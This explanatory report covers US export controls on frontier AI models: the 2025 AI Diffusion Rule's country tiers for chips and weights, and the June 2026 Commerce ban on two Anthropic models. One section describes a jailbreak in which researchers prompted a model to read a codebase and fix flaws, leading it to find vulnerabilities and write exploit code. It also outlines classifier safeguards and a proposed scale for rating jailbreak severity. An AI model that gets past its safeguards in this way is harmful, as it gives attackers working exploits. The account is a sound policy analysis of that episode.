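# Controlling access to frontier AI models among allied countries

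## Models, weights and export law

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. The ban applied equally to a British bank, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa and a Chinese state laboratory. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, US export rules treat anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident as foreign, along with any organisation incorporated outside the United States. Commerce lifted the ban on 30 June.

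US export rules for advanced AI chips depend on where the chips are going. An exporter needs a licence to ship them to China but ordinarily needs none to ship them to Britain. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these rules in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An engineer in Seattle can use the chips without any export taking place. A country tier is a group of countries that an access rule treats alike. The question is whether the most capable AI models should also have country tiers, with better terms for allies than for rivals and perhaps better terms for some allies than for others.

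### Who makes frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model loses this status as better ones appear, so a government that wants to regulate frontier models has to keep revising its threshold. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models" with heightened cybersecurity risks. When the law firm HSF Kramer reviewed the order late that month, the government had not yet published its standards.

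The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are some months behind. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that they have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and European Union members have their own AI companies and laboratories, but none has a developer that matches the American leaders, and their banks, ministries and software firms depend on foreign models.

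Britain's position shows how far such dependence can go. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The US directive of 12 June nevertheless applied to the institute's British staff as it did to other foreign nationals.

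### Models that find software flaws

Large programs contain flaws, some of which let outsiders break in. Security staff search for these vulnerabilities to repair them, and intruders do the same search to exploit them, so a model that is good at finding them is useful to both.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the company said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair important software first. This is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted organisations a model, or some of its abilities, that the public cannot use.

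According to Just Security, the main advance is in exploiting vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Attackers have historically used only 5 to 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities, because turning a flaw into a working attack took experts a lot of time. A model that does this in minutes or hours removes that obstacle, while many organisations still take weeks or months to install a patch after its release. A British bank without the model must therefore wait for others to find flaws in the software it uses, and nobody else may be looking for flaws in software the bank wrote itself.

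Withholding one company's models does not make similar capabilities unavailable elsewhere. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published by Transformer, reports that in UK AISI's tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Ten runs per model are too few to rank the two, but they show that Anthropic was not the only company whose model could complete the attack. European governments, which had little access to Mythos Preview, were already asking in the spring why a private American company should make decisions that affected their national security.

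### Chips, weights and hosted access

A country without a frontier developer can get a frontier model's abilities by buying chips and training a model, obtaining the weights of an existing model, or using a model that stays on someone else's computers. The supplier keeps a different degree of control in each case.

| | What the user also needs | What the supplier can check later | What the supplier can withdraw later |
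|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Data, engineers, electricity and time for training | Where the chips are and whom they serve, with the owner's or host country's cooperation | Future sales and support |
| **Weights** | Enough computing power to run the model | Only what the holder agrees to show | Future versions |
| **Hosted access** | An account and an internet connection | The prompts and answers it keeps | All further use |

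Chips are physical objects, so officials can inspect them after export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, may carry out checks abroad, though it undertakes to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. Some duties also last beyond the sale. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre that begins to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs a new licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose. If the owner ignores this, BIS can cut off later shipments, but the chips already installed will keep working.

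Model weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, which is why the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". The holder can copy the file, retrain the model for another purpose or remove its safeguards without the original developer seeing any of it. A developer can attach conditions when it gives weights to an ally's government or to a data centre in an allied country, but it then relies on the recipient to comply with them.

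An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer cannot control who uses it once it is released. In the week of the June ban, Moonshot and Z.ai released new open-weight models, which a user in London could download without permission from the US or Chinese government.

Hosted access means using a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Many people use models this way without opening an AI company's website, because their employer's sales software or coding tools send requests to a model in the background. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to trace all such connections after the ban, because a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through any of them.

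The provider of a hosted model can see what customers ask, refuse particular requests, close accounts and switch the model off. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get round its safeguards. The Commerce letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours neither model was available to anyone, including Americans. No exporter could have recalled chips or weights that quickly. The provider cannot recover answers it has already given, however, and a customer who has collected enough of them may be able to distil some of the model's abilities.

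### How export control works

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. In the United States, the main rules for civilian technology with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country. A re-export takes the item from one foreign country to another. The regulations cover American goods wherever they are, so an American chip that a German dealer resells to Turkey is still under US rules when it leaves Germany. They also cover some foreign products made with American technology.

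If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not cover permanent residents, naturalised citizens or refugees, so the June ban would not have applied to the Canadian engineer if they had held a green card. A similar rule applies abroad, where a French firm that holds controlled American technology may need permission before showing it to an Indian employee.

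Whether any of these transactions needs a licence depends first on the item's entry on the Commerce Control List and the item's destination. Most goods have no entry and usually need no licence. The list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026, when BIS formally removed one that it had never enforced. Technology and software that a developer has made available to the public without restriction generally fall outside the regulations, so in most cases open-weight models do too.

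BIS can also act without the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, a Commerce Department notice that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once and requires no published rule. The government does not make these letters public, and before June 2026 it had used them fairly regularly against shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce based the Anthropic letter in part on a clause about the risk that an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia. BIS reviews licence applications under that clause with a presumption of denial, which, read literally, would have applied to supplying the British bank as much as to supplying a Chinese spy agency.

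Export rules can depend on where an item is going, the nationality of the person receiving the technology, or where the customer's owner is headquartered. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. Under nationality rules, a Canadian and a Chinese engineer in the same Seattle office can need different permissions to receive the same technology. BIS uses headquarters rules for data centres because Chinese companies could rent computing power in countries where the chips were legal.

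For hosted models, the choice of test strongly affects who gets access. Suppose a British bank has a branch in Shanghai and employs a Chinese analyst in London. A headquarters test would admit all the bank's staff, a nationality test would exclude the analyst, and a location test would exclude everyone at the Shanghai branch, including any British employees.

### Whether hosted access is an export

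Export law developed around the transfer of identifiable items. Tech Policy Press asks what is exported when a model is a service that anyone can call at any time: the weights, the running of the model or the capability itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated access as an export, but most legal commentary doubts that it had the authority to do so. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The industry has long relied on them for the view that using software remotely is not an export of that software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

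Distillation is probably the best argument for Commerce's position. If a customer can rebuild part of a model from its answers, then access gives away some of the technology. A counterargument in the Harvard Law Review draws on ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. If this laborious reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat every prompt as one.

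Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that a particular answer might itself be an export if it helped someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of these tools are controlled. The theory would cover dangerous answers but not, for example, a contract summary for a bank clerk. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the provider's filters cannot separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they can.

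BIS avoided this difficulty with chips by requiring a licence for the hardware, which crosses a border before anyone abroad can rent time on it. But a model can stay on an American server while customers abroad use it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list models above some technical threshold in a temporary category of the control list. That would show developers which models concern the government, but it would not settle whether a model is exported when a foreign customer sends it a prompt.

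## The 2025 rule that sorted countries into three groups

The United States has ranked countries in its rules on model weights only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced AI chips and to the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how the ranking would have worked in practice. The rule is still the most detailed official design for such a ranking.

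BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) assumes that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, always adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer has passed checks and the country is an ally with strong export controls. BIS weighed this risk against the benefits of trade, reasoning that foreign firms would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers would need data centres abroad to serve customers there. It therefore required a licence for every destination but made exceptions that let most trade with close allies continue without one.

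### Which countries were in each group

The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said these governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology leaking to rivals, and that firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served common security and foreign policy interests. It did not explain how individual countries had met or failed these criteria. The group included only 10 of the 27 EU members, leaving out Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, among others.

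The most restricted group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing strict rules for them, including a presumption that it would refuse any licence for advanced chips.

Every other country fell into the middle group, from Poland, Switzerland and Israel to India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

A company's group depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated. A company headquartered in Warsaw could not buy chips on German terms for a data centre in Berlin. Buyers in the favoured group also had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside it, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controlled. A German cloud provider would have needed BIS's permission to let a Polish laboratory train such a model on its machines.

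### Limits on chips

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, scores about 15,800. Buyers and data-centre operators had several ways to get chips into the middle group:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
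| **Small orders** | Any buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| **Ordinary licences** | Any buyer | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| **National approval** | An operator that BIS had vetted for one country | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| **Universal approval** | A vetted operator with its headquarters in the favoured group | A share of the operator's own computing power | Depends on the operator |

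The 790 million figure capped the total BIS would license for a country over three years. BIS would presume approval below the cap and refuse licenses above it. A government could get up to double that amount if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The cap did not depend on the size of a country's economy, so India and Luxembourg had the same one.

Small orders and chips that went to approved operators did not count towards the cap. By 2027, a single approved company could therefore have held more than six times as many chips in one country as BIS would license to all of that country's ordinary buyers combined. In return, the operator had to meet security standards, remove Chinese-made advanced chips from its supply chain, show that it had no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence services, and normally give BIS a list of its customers. BIS set the allowances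 so that approved operators could build clusters about a year behind the ones it expected frontier developers to need.

Universal approval let a company build in many countries under one authorisation, but limited where it could put its computing power. No more than 25 per cent could be outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States, so one with 100,000 chips of equal power could put up to 50,000 abroad. Germany, which was in the favoured group, could have received all 50,000, while Poland, which was outside it, could have received at most 7,000.

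### The control on model weights

BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular use, counted towards this total, but collecting the training data did not. BIS estimated that producing the weights of an advanced model took thousands of advanced chips several months.

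BIS based its threshold on training operations because they roughly track a model's ability, though it was willing to consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a lower threshold would have been pointless.

Any model with published weights was exempt, however much computing power was used to train it. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold in January 2025, and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also train a published model further and keep its version closed, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, or a quarter of the current threshold if that was higher.

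The threshold could rise as open models improved. BIS would not control a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, BIS would control a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ but not one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Developers could use official guidance to judge whether a model was exempt, or ask BIS to decide. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to make the technical assessment.

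BIS argued that nobody would steal closed weights when they could download better ones. However, its test counted training operations, which don't always reflect ability. If an open-weight developer found a much more efficient training method, its model could outperform a closed model trained with more operations, yet the closed model could remain subject to the controls.

The moving threshold also gave foreign developers some influence over which models American law covered, since a strong enough open-weight release from China would have lifted the control on comparable American weights. Chinese models are only months behind, so the control would by now cover little more than the models still ahead of them.

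A developer needed no licence to send controlled weights to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in one of the 19 favoured countries. The company could be located anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but it had to store the weights in a facility that met three of BIS's security guidelines. Sending weights to companies from anywhere else required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. BIS considered this necessary because a single theft could give an adversary permanent access to a model.

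Staff nationality mattered much less than in the June 2026 ban. BIS did not apply the deemed export rule for model weights to permanent employees of companies from the favoured countries, so an American laboratory could let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights.

The control also covered the weights of closed models that companies outside the United States trained above the threshold on chips subject to US rules. A French developer of such a model would have needed a US licence to give its weights to a Polish bank, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

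BIS wrote that the rule placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or APIs, and presented this as an advantage of controlling where weights and chips were located. A bank in Warsaw could therefore send prompts to a model whose weights it could not hold.

### One model in Germany, Poland and India

Suppose an American firm has a closed model above the threshold and wants to put its weights on servers in Germany, Poland and India. The result would have depended on who held the weights:

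| | Weights on the American firm's own secure servers | Weights given to a local company | Share of the firm's chips it could place there with universal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | No licence | No licence if the company's storage is secure | Up to 50 per cent, less any chips elsewhere abroad |
| **Poland** | No licence | Licence required, refusal presumed | Up to 7 per cent |
| **India** | No licence | Licence required, refusal presumed | Up to 7 per cent |

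The firm could run its model from its own data centres in Germany, Poland and India. It could give the model's weights to a German company but, in practice, not to a Polish or Indian one. Poland, a member of both the EU and NATO, got the same terms as India. Because the test was based on corporate ownership, the firm could give the weights to a German group's subsidiary in Warsaw but not to a Polish group's subsidiary in Berlin.

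BIS thus trusted an American company in India more than a Polish company in Germany. This makes some sense for security, because the US government can inspect and punish an American firm more easily than a foreign one. The rule also meant that a middle-group country could host a frontier model without any of its own companies or agencies controlling a copy.

### How BIS withdrew the rule

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to the rule for months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule.

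BIS listed the rescission on the government's regulatory agenda as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but did not publish the notice for 18 months. In the meantime the provisions, including the licence exception for weights, stayed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The Commerce Control List therefore still had an entry for model weights when Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Enforcing that entry would not have achieved what Commerce wanted, because it did not apply to hosted access.

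The formal removal took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS deleted most of the 2025 text, including entry 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of US rules over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

### What governs chips now

After May 2025 BIS returned to the approach it had developed in 2022 and 2023. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to certain countries, and to companies from arms-embargoed countries wherever those companies operate. There are no general caps, and most allies, including Poland, can buy the chips without a licence.

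For countries that do need licences, the Trump administration has negotiated quantities case by case. On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 Commerce authorised sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Under the 2025 rule, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have had the same cap as the rest of the middle group, unless their governments gave assurances or their companies won approval. Individual deals can reflect a country's circumstances, but other governments cannot tell from them what terms they would get.

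A July 2025 executive order set up the American AI Exports Program to promote sales abroad. The government asks groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and it offers federal support to the packages it selects. The order left export licensing in place, so a package with advanced chips still needs a licence wherever one would otherwise be required.

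BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below set limits on performance and memory speed. The gap between the top and bottom groups is therefore smaller for these chips than it was in 2025.

#### The May 2026 guidance on headquarters

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, even for use elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), companies then asked BIS whether the requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the rule.

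On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers their subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence for chips that a German company there can buy without one.

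The guidance concerned the company that receives the chips, but did not settle what happens when a Malaysian or German company buys them and rents computing power to a Chinese customer.

#### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

BIS addressed that gap with its rule of 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and that it was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips.

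An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. That is less than half the amount the 2025 rule would have let a single middle-group buyer import each year without a licence. BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres that share work as one system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several such sites.

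The requirement applies everywhere, including in countries that can buy chips freely, and it covers American chips inside foreign products, however small their share of the product's value. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

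The same rule introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. A qualifying American company can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. As in the 2025 provisions on weights, a company's nationality can matter more than where it builds.

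Under these rules, the American firm in the example can ordinarily ship chips to Germany, Poland and India without a licence, and it can give the model's weights to a local company in any of the three. The United States still sorts countries into looser tiers for chips, but it no longer has a published rule that ranks allies for access to weights.

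## US orders on named models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to control AI models by name, in addition to its general rules for chips. In June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models by letter. After that it relied mostly on requests, which the companies followed. None of these decisions ranked one ally above another. When officials distinguished by country, they separated American organisations from all others.

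### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a category of "covered frontier models" and a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to them. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, a developer may offer the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse, shared by several federal agencies, for software vulnerabilities.

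According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked since April with the federal agencies developing the order, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The order left participation voluntary, so officials who wanted to stop a release needed a different legal power. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law.

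### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the public, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

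Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its trusted access programme for defensive security work. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the 12 June ban in an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

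Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. It said it was recalling a commercial product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its other models stayed available worldwide, so a British bank lost Fable 5 but could still use Opus 4.8, which already handled questions blocked on Fable.

### What prompted the letter

The government did not explain its decision in public, and the accounts that emerged over the next few days differ.

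Lutnick's letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, adds that he did not justify the need for the restrictions. He gave no evidence that the risk was greater on 12 June than when the models came out three days earlier.

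Anthropic attributes the decision to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the method it had seen was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

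Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the ban did not keep the abilities in Amazon's report from foreign users, who could get them from a Chinese model.

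Anthropic had a stake in the result, and its comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers found. The government might have worried that others would get further with the same method. CAISI later tested the safeguards in place in June and the new ones and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That weakens the case for urgency, although it does not rule out a better jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

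A senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying its reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved its deployment. Both sources were anonymous, and their accounts are compatible if officials approved the launch and then disliked how Anthropic responded to the Amazon report.

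Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the June letter, which came from a different department. More than 80 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

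### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the letter. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

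The government had dropped its nationality test for these organisations. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian power company could not. Officials had let Mythos 5, the less restricted model, return first because they could name the organisations that would use it. They kept their ban on Fable 5, the public version, for another four days.

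| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **9 to 12 June** | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| **12 to 26 June** | No customers | No customers |
| **26 to 30 June** | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| **From 1 July** | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

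Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It still had to agree with the government on how to extend Mythos 5 access to the rest of Glasswing, including the foreign partners.

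The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for joint research.

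In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. This affects American and foreign programmers alike, whereas the June ban was meant to affect only foreigners.

#### A common measure for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the episode had shown the need for an agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity, without which governments cannot say consistently when they should intervene. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

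- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second, because it unlocked only one kind of routine task. It might score higher on effort, since it needed little more than a plain request. A government could use a scale like this to justify an intervention based on the model's behaviour, but the scale would not explain why the intervention should apply only to foreigners.

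Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's approach as volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. The volatility was a practical problem for foreign customers because the ban came without notice, lasted 18 days, and could be reimposed by another letter.

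### The legal dispute

Lutnick's first legal ground was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. His second was the clause in the export regulations about military intelligence users in listed countries.

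Both grounds work only if export law covers a model and giving someone access to it counts as an export. Mayer Brown considers the government's position on each point new.

#### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law counts information as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, as a factory needs plans to build a machine tool. Lutnick did not identify which item someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone used the word for systems like Fable.

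The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by controlling model weights. Mayer Brown notes that if the June letter controlled the model itself, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code.

#### Whether access is an export

BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, provided the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter at the end of June.

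If BIS now takes the opposite view, the effects could reach well beyond Anthropic. An American company that sells an AI security tool through the cloud might need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign employees who maintain its AI systems, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with the offensive output of two unusually capable models and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. The letter's withdrawal left companies without an official answer.

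#### Why the clause reached allies

The clause on military intelligence matters most for allies in this dispute. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about Chinese or Russian intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using a clause tied to particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person.

A defender of the letter could answer that a Chinese service would not open an account in its own name but might work through a company in Britain or Canada. BIS already uses similar reasoning when it requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can close a suspicious account, while BIS cannot retrieve a chip. It also doesn't justify trusting Americans more, since a foreign service could work through an American company too.

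#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would settle part of the argument. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after less than 15 minutes of debate. All the votes against came from Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). It was still there in August 2026.

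Even with the bill's power over remote access, BIS would have to show that a particular model was an item under its jurisdiction. It would also have to decide which countries the licence requirement covered, so the law could support either a worldwide ban or a tiered system with exceptions for allies.

#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, to have the directive in the June letter set aside. It said it would also seek an order suspending the directive in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, and it relied on Fable 5 to build and run its platform. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues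 US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The case could have tested whether remote access is an export, but Legion dropped it in July after Anthropic restored the models. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", in a comment reproduced in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

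Her remark points to a difficulty for any later challenge, because Commerce can end a short ban before a judge rules on whether it was lawful, then send a new letter on the same legal theory.

### Control by request

The government has also influenced access without using export law. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks, and called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

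It is not entirely clear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Wingrove and Metz report that the government had approved them. If officials could remove a name, the arrangement worked like a licence, but if they only received the list, OpenAI still decided who got the model.

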